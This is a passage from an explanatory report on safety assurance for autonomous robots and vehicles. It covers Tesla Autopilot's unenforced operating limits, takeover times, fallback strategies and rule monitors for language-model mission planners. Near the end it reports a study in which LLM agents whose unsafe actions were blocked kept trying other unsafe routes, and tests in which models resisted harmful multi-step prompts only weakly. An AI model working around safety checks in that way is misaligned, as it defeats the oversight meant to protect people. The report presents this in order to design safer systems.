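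As in the debris study, the Dafny proof applies to a model, while the robot runs Python code. According to the team's description, the interceptor lets the robot move again when no new stop signals arrive, but in the Dafny model it does so only after an explicit message cancels the stop. This difference affects safety because it concerns when the robot may start moving again.

Nothing in the proofs shows that 5 cm is enough. *Safe-ROS* does not calculate a stopping distance, but the buffer formula gives a rough answer. With the reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 1 m/s² from the earlier example, and ignoring position error, the robot stops within 5 cm only if:

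0.3v + v²/2 ≤ 0.05

This holds up to about 0.14 m/s. At 0.5 m/s, the robot would need 27.5 cm to stop and would hit the obstacle. A faster reaction or better brakes would raise the limit, but an error of 5 cm in the measured distance would use up the whole margin even at very low speed. The published code compares the 5 cm with the shortest distance in the laser scan, which is measured from the scanner's own position. If the scanner sits back from the edge of the robot and nothing corrects for this, the real gap is smaller than the measured one.

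The safety system is less independent than it should be because it shares the laser scanner, the computer and the vehicle with the navigation software. If the scanner failed, both would lose its data. They are separate programs written in different programming languages, which gives some protection against the same bug affecting both. The team's goal is full separation, with different computers and duplicate sensors.

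The team points out that stopping may also leave the robot in danger if it comes to rest beside a hazard. The interceptor blocks all movement, including reversing, so a robot stopped beside a wall cannot back away while the stop is in force. The team accepts that, for a rule this simple, a hardware switch that cuts the power would do the same job. The case for a programmable agent rests on what it might do later, such as guiding the robot back to a door along stored waypoints, which the team has not yet built.

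### Tesla's Autopilot: stated limits without enforcement

Tesla's Autopilot shows what can happen when a manufacturer states an operating envelope but does not enforce it. Autopilot is a Level 2 (partial automation) system in SAE's scheme. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's published conditions covered highways with a central divider, clear lane markings and no cross traffic, and excluded city streets, sharp curves and bad weather with poor visibility.

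On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S hit the trailer of a lorry that was crossing a divided road with occasional intersections, and the Tesla's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). According to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017), Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on such roads, but the software allowed automated steering there at up to 90 mph. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the system had "worked as designed", and Reuters (2017) reported that the road safety agency NHTSA had found no evidence of a defect.

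The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for. Sumwalt said that manufacturers should be able to do this with satellite positioning and maps, according to the Californian broadcaster KQED. This check is much simpler than driving, because the car only has to look up the type of road it is on and keep Autopilot off if the system was not designed for that type.

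The five other companies replied and described the steps they were taking. Tesla told the NTSB during a later investigation that such limits "are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems", because the driver decides where to use them. It said Autopilot was also safe on undivided roads, as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take control.

This position has some logic, because a driver can recognise an unsuitable road that a map lists wrongly, and most driver aids leave the decision to the driver. But it makes the driver responsible for enforcing the envelope, and people are poor at watching a machine that usually works. Before the Williston crash, the driver had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37.5 minutes that the automation was on. The NTSB also objected to Autopilot checking for attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. A hand on the wheel gives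 little indication of where the driver is looking.

In another fatal crash, in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, Autopilot steered a car out of its lane towards a concrete-backed crash barrier 560 feet (171 m) ahead. The car hit the barrier 5.9 seconds later. By the buffer formula, an attentive driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked at 7 m/s² would have stopped from 65 mph in about 104 m, well short of the barrier. But the driver was probably distracted by a game on his phone. Autopilot at that time could allow up to three minutes without hands on the wheel, and it gave no warning in the last seconds before the crash.

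After the Williston crash, Tesla shortened the delay before these warnings. *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*, from the European road safety group ETSC, adds that their timing now also depended on the type of road. The software could therefore take the road into account, but it would still run on unsuitable roads.

In March 2019, a Tesla with Autopilot on drove into a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, as another had in the earlier Williston crash, and the Tesla's driver died. More than 34 roads and driveways joined the highway within about five miles. The NTSB called the conditions clearly outside Autopilot's design domain. It concluded that the crash might not have happened if NHTSA had made carmakers restrict such systems to their design domains after Williston. NHTSA had replied that it had no plans to verify those restrictions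 and would act if it found a pattern of defects.

A restriction by road type would have addressed only part of the problem. It would have applied at Williston and Delray Beach, but not in Mountain View, where the highway's lane markings were worn, or in Culver City, California, where a Tesla hit a stationary fire engine in 2018. E&E News' *Feds* reported that the NTSB blamed the Culver City crash on both the driver's inattention and a design that allowed it. To enforce the full envelope, the car would have to monitor the lane markings, the visibility and the driver as well as its location.

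### What has happened since

In 2020 the NTSB classed Tesla's response to the recommendation as unacceptable. By October 2021 Tesla had still not officially replied, according to a letter from the NTSB's chair described in Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. Official investigations continued after a recall of Autopilot in December 2023. In 2024 NHTSA opened one into Tesla's more capable system, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), after crashes in which it failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. In 2026 NHTSA moved that investigation to a stage that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*).

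*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 crashes with these systems in July 2026, the highest monthly total so far. Four were fatal. The count does not show how many crashes happened outside the design conditions, or whether the software caused them. Investigators of a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to the floor.

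*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two recent cases in which Teslas stood still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software stopped the cars. Either way, a monitor that simply stopped the cars would not have made them safe.

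## What happens when the robot leaves its operating conditions

A robot can leave its operating conditions even if nobody has made a mistake. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a flash flood covers the road in front of a self-driving car that can't drive safely through water. For such cases, Stage 7 of SACE requires developers to show that the system detects when it is leaving its operational domain model (ODM), crosses the boundary safely, and has a minimum risk strategy, a way of keeping the risk low once it is outside.

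Hawkins and colleagues begin by describing the surroundings outside the ODM and looking for hazards there. For example, a storm may blow a drone out to sea, where it loses contact with its base and landing may be the wrong response. The description covers only what somebody has thought of, so they allow it to be approximate, but it should at least establish whether the robot's sensors and communications will still work.

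### Recognising the boundary

A robot may have no sensor for a condition in its ODM and have to use a proxy. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose ODM sets a maximum rainfall intensity. The car's only rain sensor controls the windscreen wipers, so the car treats the switch to rapid wiping as the limit. This is acceptable in their example because the wipers speed up at a lower intensity than the ODM's maximum, which makes the car react early. But spray from a lorry could trigger the sensor on a dry day, and a fault could stop it from detecting a downpour, so developers have to test the proxy too.

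A robot may use a simplified boundary with a safety margin. For example, a drone can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but it uses 12 km/h as its limit. One number is easier to check than two, and the margin allows for sensor errors. Whether the margin is large enough depends on what the drone measures. If it compares only the average wind speed with the 12 km/h limit, a wind averaging 11 km/h with gusts of 22 km/h passes the check, even though the gusts exceed the real limit of 20 km/h.

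The margin also has to cover delays. Suppose the wind rises steadily by 1 km/h every 10 seconds, and the drone averages its readings over the last 20 seconds. The average lags by about 10 seconds, so when it reaches 12 km/h, the true wind speed is already 13 km/h. The drone then has 20 seconds before the wind reaches 15 km/h. If the drone needs 30 seconds to land, it will still be in the air when it leaves its ODM.

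Some operating conditions have gaps in the middle of their range. A program that looks for tumours in medical images may be suitable only for patients aged 40–45 and 65–85, because its developers had no training data for the ages between. A check that the patient is between 40 and 85 would wrongly accept a 55-year-old.

Near a limit, small fluctuations can make a robot switch rapidly between "inside" and "outside". As with the switch between a complex and a simple controller, this can be prevented with hysteresis, a gap between the threshold for leaving a state and the threshold for returning to it. The drone could switch to "outside" when the wind reaches 12 km/h and back to "inside" only when it drops below 9 km/h. But after one strong gust, the drone would then stay on the ground in a steady 10 km/h wind, even though it can fly safely in it. Another way to prevent rapid switching is to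 keep the drone "outside" for a minimum time.

Developers then examine four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. In each, the robot can make six errors. It may recognise the boundary too early or too late, report one that isn't there, miss a real one, or keep its conclusion for too short or too long. That makes 24 possible errors, and developers need to mitigate every hazardous one.

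### Four states and the transitions between them

SACE describes a robot's position relative to its ODM with four states, shown here for the waste-store robot.

| | Inside the ODM | Outside the ODM |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous** | The robot drives itself along a dry aisle | The robot drives itself through standing water |
| **Not autonomous** | An operator drives it along a dry aisle | An operator drives it through standing water |

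Of the 12 possible transitions between these states, Hawkins and colleagues list two that should never happen. In both, the robot starts operating autonomously outside its ODM. This means there is an error in its detection or processing, whereas a robot that is already operating autonomously can leave its ODM because its surroundings suddenly change. Tesla's software allowed something similar when it let people use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, although the driver was still responsible.

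An interlock that prevents autonomous operation from starting until the robot has confirmed every limit is a safeguard, but it can also strand the robot in a hazard. If the radio link fails while an operator is driving the waste-store robot through standing water, the interlock would leave the robot there, absorbing radiation. Without the interlock, the robot could try to drive out by itself, which is one of the two forbidden transitions.

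Ending autonomous operation can also be unsafe. An autonomous ship in a seaway of varying width may have to hand control to its crew every time the channel narrows. It may keep control for too long in a narrow channel, or give it up in a wide one when the crew are not ready. A route with wider channels would require fewer handovers.

### Minimum risk strategies

The best response depends on the robot and its surroundings, and a strategy that works in one environment can do harm in another.

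| Strategy | Where it works | Where it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Return inside the ODM | A submersible that has sunk too deep rises to its permitted depth | A car diverted off a motorway would have to drive back against the traffic |
| Stop | A slow robot in an empty warehouse | A car with another close behind it |
| Surface | A submarine in open water | A submarine under an ice shelf |
| Land | A drone over an empty field | A drone over the sea, or in a mine with methane |
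| Enter safe mode | A satellite that has lost contact with the ground | A spacecraft in the middle of a landing |
| Hand over to a person | A ship in open water with its crew on the bridge | A car seconds from an obstacle, with a driver who is reading |

A spacecraft's safe mode is a set of behaviours that protect the spacecraft. A satellite might turn its solar panels towards the sun, point its antenna at the ground and listen for commands. Hawkins and colleagues suggest similar behaviours for underwater robots, which must also avoid endangering ships and people while they wait.

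The waste-store robot needs different responses to different limits. If dust blocks its sensors, it should stop, because it might otherwise hit a container. If the dose rate rises above 15 Gy per hour, it should leave. If both happen at once, these responses conflict, so someone has to decide beforehand which takes priority. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the people who make such decisions often don't bear the risk. For example, engineers judge what is acceptable in a self-driving car, but its occupants and other road users may be hurt. In the waste store, a worker might have to fetch the robot if it fails, so whoever sets the priority should record their reasons.

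### Stopping in traffic

The Safe-ROS team noted that a stopped robot may still be in danger. On a road, it can also endanger others. Many plans for remotely driven cars assume that a car will brake to a standstill if it loses its connection. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of this braking from about 186,000 starting situations, based on recordings of traffic on a straight urban road. A simulated human driver in the car behind had to react to the braking. Any immediate, substantial braking to a standstill led to high collision rates.

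Drivers can often anticipate that the car ahead will brake, for instance because they see a red light or a child in the road, but they can't see that it has lost its connection. Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, and the driver behind reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s². If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind needs a gap of about 18 m to avoid a collision. If the car ahead brakes at 4 m/s², a gap of about 6 m is enough. But the gentler stop takes 24 m instead of 12, and nobody is steering the car or watching the road ahead while it stops.

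One proposed solution is for the remote driver to always keep a "free corridor" ahead of the car, long enough for it to stop in. This protects people in front but not necessarily those behind, because the car still has to brake hard if the corridor is short.

The simulation shows that "stop if the link fails" needs its own safety argument. It covers only two cars in a straight line, and it doesn't estimate how often such crashes would happen on real roads.

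### How long a driver needs to take over

Handing control to a person avoids some of these problems only if the person is ready in time. Hawkins and colleagues warn that drivers have needed around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's position in its lane. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) is the source of this figure and used a moving driving simulator at the University of Leeds.

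Each participant made three 88 km drives on a simulated three-lane motorway, with automation that steered and kept to a target speed of 70 mph. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes, and the participant drove for a minute. In another, it switched off after the participant looked away from the road for at least 10 seconds. In the third, it stayed on until roadworks or a stranded vehicle near the end reduced the road to one lane. The researchers tracked the drivers' eyes and measured their steering and position in the lane.

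Drivers made few steering corrections for about the first 10 seconds after the automation switched off, then made many. Their steering became steady after 35–40 seconds, in which time a car at 70 mph covers 1.1 to 1.25 km. It took this long whether or not drivers could predict the handover, but those who could kept their eyes on the road more steadily and had better control.

Merat and colleagues report results for 37 drivers, but the published statistics imply that only 20 contributed to the analysis of lane position over time, and 24 to the analysis of steering. All the participants had taken part in two earlier studies with the same simulator and automation, so new users might take longer. The drivers also didn't face an emergency at the moment of each timed handover.

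*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites a much shorter average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These figures are compatible with the Leeds result because they measure the time until the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. A driver can turn the wheel after three seconds and still be weaving half a minute later. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* also treats the first response as only one stage of taking over, and the 2026 paper cites studies in which quick responses went with poorer control.

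Researchers have mostly recommended warning times of 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues argue against any fixed time, because some drivers take far longer than average. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the average buffer was 6 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. However, drivers may mistake a very long warning for a false alarm.

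For ships, Rødseth and colleagues required the automation to stay safe for longer than an operator needs to take over. For cars, the time this rule requires depends heavily on what counts as taking over. Three seconds may be enough for an attentive driver to start braking, but a driver may need 40 seconds before they can steer accurately through roadworks.

### Skill, authority and too many requests

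People lose skills they rarely use. An operator who takes over twice a year gets little practice, and both occasions are likely to be difficult, because the automation handles the easy conditions. Operators may also fail to step in when they should, as some Autopilot drivers did, or they may misunderstand what the system is doing and override it when it is behaving safely.

Hawkins and colleagues also warn about unclear authority. Suppose the waste-store robot is returning to the entrance on its own when the radio link comes back and the operator starts to steer. If both can send commands, the robot may do something that neither set of commands was meant to produce. If the operator leaves the steering to the robot while the robot waits for commands, nobody is in control. A sensible rule would be for the robot to continue its minimum risk strategy until the operator explicitly accepts control,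 and then to stop issuing its own commands.

Handover can also fail because too many vehicles need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and blocked traffic. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the power cut also took down mobile networks. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo, quoted by Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, said a spike in these requests created a backlog that delayed responses. Some stopped taxis also blocked others.

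A backlog of requests can grow quickly. If ten operators each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 20 a minute. If 40 arrive every minute, 200 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the last of them will wait another ten. A safety case that tests one car with one operator would not reveal this. Waymo said it would improve how its software handles power cuts (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025).

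### Returning home in a mine

A drone that loses its signal in a mine has no operator to hand control to, so the ASUMI project developed a function that flies the drone home. *Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments* (Ryan, Badyal et al., 2024) describes this function. A pilot flies the drone from a main corridor into newly blasted side tunnels that people may not enter. If the signal fails there, landing on the spot could damage the drone on the uneven floor or cause an explosion, and nobody could safely fetch it.

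The first version records every command from the pilot, such as turns and changes of speed, and plays them back in reverse. The drone re-enters each side tunnel it has visited, which takes longer than necessary, but the route was clear on the way out. Flyability's Elios 3, a commercial inspection drone, has a similar function for places such as underground nuclear waste stores, according to DroneDJ (2023).

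The route may no longer be clear, because rocks continue to fall after blasting. The drone can also drift off the route when dust gets into the rotors or a draught pushes it sideways. Reversing the commands can make this drift worse. Suppose a steady draught pushes the drone left at 5 cm per second, and the pilot steers right at the same speed to stay on course. On the way back, the reversed command steers left while the draught still pushes left, so the drone moves off course at 10 cm per second and is 3 m from its route after half a minute.

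Ryan and colleagues therefore added requirements. The drone should find its position from reflective markers on the corridor roof and steer around obstacles. If it can't find a way home, it should move to the nearest marker and hover. Landing was too dangerous as a first response, so the drone should land there only if the signal has not returned by the end of its permitted flying time. The mine also has to ensure that nobody places or moves objects in the area during a flight.

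The software does not yet meet these requirements. The side tunnels have no markers, and the drone's camera faces forwards, so images from the outward flight don't match what it sees on the way back. Simulation tests exposed an error that stopped the drone from reversing its commands, and the team corrected it. The tests didn't show that the drone could use markers, avoid obstacles or carry out the fallback landing. The simulated drone could pass through tunnel walls without registering a collision, and repeated runs gave different results. The simulation helped improve the design but provides little evidence that the drone would get back in a real mine.

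### Remote driving only where the car can reach safety alone

Companies often present remote driving as a way for a self-driving car to continue beyond its operational design domain (ODD). For example, a car that can't handle roadworks asks a remote driver to take it through. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the connection fails among the roadworks, the car has to fall back on the same automation that couldn't handle them.

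Operators currently decide where to allow remote driving mainly based on mobile network quality. The proposal, dated May 2026, would instead allow it only where the vehicle can reach a safe stop without any connection. A separate on-board system would be used only to bring the car to safety, and its abilities would set the limits of remote driving. This system would have to assess its surroundings, because braking blindly in a straight line would not be enough.

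The method classifies each set of conditions according to which systems can cope. In the worked example, the route is a motorway with a limit of 80 km/h:

| Conditions | Self-driving | Remote driving | Safe stop without a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Snow | No | No | Not guaranteed |

The car drives itself in dry weather, and a remote driver can take over in rain. A regulator could approve the route for summer and refuse it for winter. If the car approaches the limit of remote driving, it can return control to the automation where conditions allow, or stop while a safe stop is still possible. The remaining danger is that nobody notices the limit, so recognizing it is as important here as in SACE.

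Brettin and colleagues propose a way of defining permitted conditions but did not test it in a vehicle or a simulation. Its main advantage is that safety no longer depends on a perfect connection, which no company can guarantee. Its main drawback is that it needs an on-board system, which they accept would amount to Level 4 automation because no driver is there to correct it. Companies often turn to remote driving to avoid building such a system. Bringing a car to a safe stop should still be easier than completing the journey. One of the four researchers works for Vay, which operates remotely driven cars.

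In the waste store, the rule would forbid the operator from driving the robot into standing water unless the robot had a tested way of getting out by itself. The rule would also need a different definition of a safe stop because of the radiation. Brettin and colleagues suggest that emergencies, such as rescuing people after a disaster, might justify driving beyond the limit. A site that sends robots into damaged buildings may face that choice on ordinary missions, and would have to decide in advance when losing the robot is acceptable.

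## Missions given in ordinary language

The waste store's engineers wrote down the inspection mission before anyone assessed its safety. An operator could instead type a request in plain English, and a general-purpose AI model, trained on a vast range of text and often images, could turn it into a plan within seconds. The robot might still only drive, measure and return, but nobody would know beforehand which combinations of these tasks it would have to perform.

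When operators give missions in ordinary language, there are too many possible combinations of actions to assess in advance. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) describes a mission planner for farm robots that had nine actions to choose from in tests with farmers' requests. Some missions needed more than 20 steps. Choosing from nine actions 20 times gives about 12 billion billion possible sequences, before counting different distances and directions. Engineers can still assess the separate actions and the process that produces the plans, but they have to check each plan after the operator has asked for it.

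### From a sentence to a moving robot

A typical system takes five steps between the instruction and the robot's movement:

1. **Translation.** A model rewrites the instruction in a formal language. This may be temporal logic or the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes the objects, the starting state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of each action.
2. **Linking.** The system connects the words to its own symbols, and the symbols to real objects and places. Researchers call this grounding.
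3. **Planning.** A model or a conventional planning program works out the actions.
4. **Checking.** Software compares the plan with the translated instruction, with fixed safety rules, or with both.
5. **Execution.** The robot carries out the plan, and something or someone judges whether it succeeded.

Not every system takes all five. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of designs. SayCan, a 2022 system, is at one end. It uses a language model to score descriptions of the robot's skills and weights each score by the estimated chance that the skill will work from the current state. The robot performs the skill with the highest weighted score, then the process repeats. At the other end, the model writes a whole program that makes these choices as it runs. The difference affects safety because engineers can read, test and store a program before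 the robot moves, but can check only the next action when a system chooses one action at a time.

### A mistranslated inspection

Suppose an operator of the waste-store robot types, "Take readings at points 1, 2 and 3 in that order. If it gets too hot in there, come straight back." People who work with radioactive material often use "hot" to mean highly radioactive. The robot's software uses the symbol *dose_high* for a reading above 10 Gy per hour and *temp_high* for air above 40 °C. The table shows how the system processes the instruction, with p as a placeholder for "it gets too hot".

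| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Translation | (¬reading2 W reading1) ∧ (¬reading3 W reading2) ∧ F(reading3 ∨ p) ∧ G(p → X(¬reading U entrance)) |
| Linking | p means *temp_high* |
| Planning | Measure at points 1, 2 and 3, but go to the entrance as soon as *temp_high* is true |
| Checking | Every run of the plan satisfies the formula |
| Execution | At point 2 the dose rate is 12 Gy per hour and the air is at 18 °C, so the robot drives on to point 3 |

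The logical form is a reasonable reading of the sentence, and the plan satisfies the formula. However, one incorrect link between a word and a symbol removes the mission's main protection against radiation.

The operator asked the robot to come back if it got too hot, and presumably assumed it would come back anyway. A literal translation also omits this assumption, so a robot that takes three normal readings and then stays at point 3 has completed its mission. At 5 Gy per hour, its camera would use up the planned 100 Gy in 20 hours.

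A current model told that the robot was in a nuclear store would probably interpret "hot" correctly and add the return. If it didn't, the check would not reveal the mistake, because at this stage it proves only that the plan meets the translated specification. Suppose the translation is right for 95% of missions and every plan satisfies its formula. Every mission would then pass the check, but one in 20 would not be what the operator asked for.

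Watching the robot may not reveal the mistake either. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that a misread goal can stay hidden while the robot seems competent at every step, and cause a failure only much later. In the example, the robot behaves correctly until it reaches point 2.

### How often translations are right

*GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) measures how much accuracy systems lose when they link words to symbols. It divides the work into lifting, translation and grounding. For the instruction "Eventually pick up the package from room A", lifting replaces the action with a placeholder, which gives "Eventually prop1". Translation turns this into F prop1, and grounding replaces prop1 with the system's own terms, pick_up(package1, roomA).

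The tests used instructions from three simulated settings. The first two columns of results are for Lang2LTL, an earlier system from 2023.

| Setting | Lang2LTL: correct logical form | Lang2LTL: correct form and symbols | GinSign: correct form and symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 100% | 73.6% | 98.3% |
| Search and rescue | 100% | 59.0% | 93.4% |
| Warehouse | 100% | 38.8% | 95.0% |

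Lang2LTL got every logical form right, but in the warehouse more than 60% of its formulas referred to the wrong things. People there often used words that weren't on the system's list, such as "bookbag" when the list had only "backpack".

GinSign narrows the choice in two stages. A small language model first picks the type of action from a list of four to seven. Each action accepts only certain types of object, so the model then chooses among objects of those types. "Deliver", for example, needs an item and a location, and the model can't put a location where the item belongs. This prevents nonsensical links but not plausible wrong ones. Both *dose_high* and *temp_high* are true-or-false conditions, so sorting by type would not have prevented the waste-store error.

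The high scores also depend on familiar vocabulary. When English and colleagues tested the model on warehouse objects whose names they had left out of its training, its F1 score for choosing the right object fell from 94.2% to 66.7%. F1 penalizes both wrong and missed links. GinSign also cannot translate missions that include numbers or time limits, such as "above 10 Gy per hour" or "within 15 minutes".

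Translation into PDDL looks much less accurate. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of AI agents that plan and act, and called specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL had the right meaning. Models usually produce syntactically valid PDDL, so a syntax checker would accept many of the wrong translations.

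These figures are not directly comparable with GinSign's. A PDDL translation may have to describe the whole starting situation as well as the request, which gives the model more to get wrong, while GinSign's tests supplied a fixed list of symbols. Dantas and colleagues also rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of their nine main claims, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. Newer models will probably score higher on both tests, but a site still needs an error rate for its own instructions and robot, which a warehouse benchmark cannot provide.

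### Linking symbols to real places

A system can choose the right symbol and still be wrong about where the object is or what state it is in. Some newer systems link words directly to camera images. In *OWLS* (Ku, Tevere and colleagues, 2026), an operator describes in words the kind of terrain a rover can cross. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, scores every pixel of a camera image by how well it fits the description. The system projects the scores onto the ground and converts them into speeds, and a planner looks for the quickest route. The system needs no training on labelled terrain and only one camera to sense its surroundings. The team tested it on a physical rover indoors and off-road, and on simulated Mars and Moon rovers across 200 computer-generated terrains.

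The method relies on similar-looking terrain having similar physical properties. That is a sensible assumption for loose sand and rock fields, but it may fail in the waste store, where a thin film of water can halve the robot's braking while barely changing how the concrete looks. An instruction to "stay on the dry floor" would then be translated correctly but linked to the wrong patch of floor.

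The robot's own work can also make a link out of date. If it moves a drum and the operator then types "measure behind the drum", an old map would send the robot to the wrong place. Quartey describes a system called REALM that keeps an editable three-dimensional model of the scene. REALM predicts what a planned action will move and updates that part of the model, so the robot can interpret the next instruction using the objects' new positions.

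Software may also be wrong about whether the robot has finished. Li and colleagues report a test of 13 detectors that used vision-language models to assess whether a robot had succeeded in handling an object. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. If that detector is equally good at recognising successes and failures, it accepts 23 of every 100 failed attempts as successes. For the waste-store robot, a stored reading and a measured position are better evidence of success than a model's assessment of a camera image.

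### A planner for farm robots

Zuzuárregui and Carpin's planner, published in June 2026, is an attempt to check the translation as well as the plan, with no person involved. It uses three models:

1. The first model writes a plan, using only the actions on a list that the robot supports.
2. The second model independently writes a temporal logic formula for the same instruction. The two share only the number of tasks each has found, because the researchers noticed that sharing anything more made the models influence each other.
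3. A program generates sample runs that satisfy the formula, such as "move to the northernmost tree, take the temperature, find it low, measure carbon dioxide".
4. The third model, the arbiter, reads the original instruction and decides whether the sample runs match it. If not, the second model tries again.
5. Once the arbiter accepts the runs, the model checker SPIN tests the plan against the formula. If the plan fails, the first model has to rewrite it.

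The system allows ten retries per mission. Zuzuárregui and Carpin tested 14 missions five times each and ran the robots only in simulation. A run counted as a success if all three models agreed, SPIN accepted the plan and the plan did what the user wanted.

| Missions | Successful runs | Conflicts found | Conflicts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with explicit wording | 24 of 25 | 6 | 5 |
| Five with vaguer wording | 19 of 25 | 10 | 5 |
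| Four from farmers | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

An explicitly worded mission uses a phrase such as "less than 30 °C" where a vague one uses "low". One mission with nested conditions succeeded in all five runs when worded explicitly, but in only two when worded vaguely. Another did slightly better with vague wording, and there were too few runs to show how much wording matters. The farmers' missions were simpler in that none contained an "if". They came from about 50 requests collected at two farms, and the researchers used only those the robot could perform.

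One instruction, for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", could mean two readings between the trees, two at each tree or one at each. The arbiter rejected the first interpretation, and the second model changed its formula. So the system detected the ambiguity but resolved it without asking the farmer. The researchers also describe a version in which a person judges the sample runs, but they did not test it.

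The three models are not fully independent, because two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the plan and the formula and may misread a phrase in the same way. The arbiter, GPT-5, comes from a different company, so it is the best protection against a shared mistake. When SPIN finds a mismatch, the system treats the plan as wrong, although the arbiter may have approved a faulty formula.

One farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds in a field that measures about 285 by 275 feet. The planner had the field's dimensions but still produced a plan that would have taken the robot over the boundary. What appears to be the same mission counts as a success in all five runs because the plan matched the farmer's request. The formulas had no general rule against leaving the field. The system accepts only formulas that a finite run can satisfy, which excludes "always". It would have allowed "stay inside the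 field until the job is done", but neither the farmer nor the model included that rule.

### Rules that apply to every mission

If a safety rule applies whatever the operator types, it doesn't depend on how the operator's words are translated. Engineers can write such rules in advance and validate them like any other requirement. For the waste store, the rules could include limits already in the mission definition, such as the reading at which the robot must turn back, the time limit and the minimum distance from containers.

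A simple program checks each action the model proposes against these rules and blocks any that breaks one. In the mistranslated mission, the turn-back rule would have stopped the robot from driving on to point 3, and the time limit would have made it return after three normal readings. Applying these two rules doesn't require knowing what the operator meant by "hot".

Rules about dose, time and battery charge are the most dependable because the robot measures these directly. A rule about containers works only if the robot can recognise a container, so it shares some of the weaknesses of the linking step.

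Dantas and colleagues consider this kind of monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety on agents that use language models. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by about 65%, leaving about a third of them. But its guarantees cover only single actions or short sequences, and a plan can be unsafe even if each action seems acceptable. Suppose a rule forbids the robot to start a drive with less than 20% charge. The robot could start another leg with 25% and arrive 60 m from the entrance with 19%. The return would take 30% at 0.5% per metre, so the robot would already be stranded when the rule first stopped it from driving. The precondition in the original driving task avoids this because it includes the charge for the return.

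Blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure that the agent finds a safe way to do the job. In a study of agents that handle transactions with software tools, a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the checker blocked one unsafe route, the agents tried another. Each new unsafe attempt is another chance for the checker to fail. If it has a 94% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 46% (1 − 0.94¹⁰). This is a single study, and its agents did not control robots. A robot that keeps trying new routes in a radioactive room also absorbs more radiation. After two or three blocked actions, it would be safer for the robot to abandon the mission and return by its known path.

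Some operators may also mean harm. Dantas and colleagues cite tests in which leading models showed limited resistance to simple prompts meant to make them perform harmful multi-step tasks. This is another reason to keep the rules in a separate program that the operator's text cannot change.

### Planning Perseverance's drives on Mars

In December 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used a general-purpose model to plan routes for the Perseverance rover. Signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone to steer a rover from Earth, so for 28 years human planners have studied the terrain and marked routes with waypoints, usually no more than 100 m apart. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models did this work for two drives. They analysed orbital images and terrain slope data, identified features such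 as boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a continuous path with waypoints.

Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a virtual replica of Perseverance and checked more than 500,000 variables to make sure they were compatible with the rover's flight software. The rover drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m on 10 December.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude planned the route. The engineers first gave it data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then wrote commands in Rover Markup Language, a format developed for an earlier Mars mission. It built the path from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its draft.

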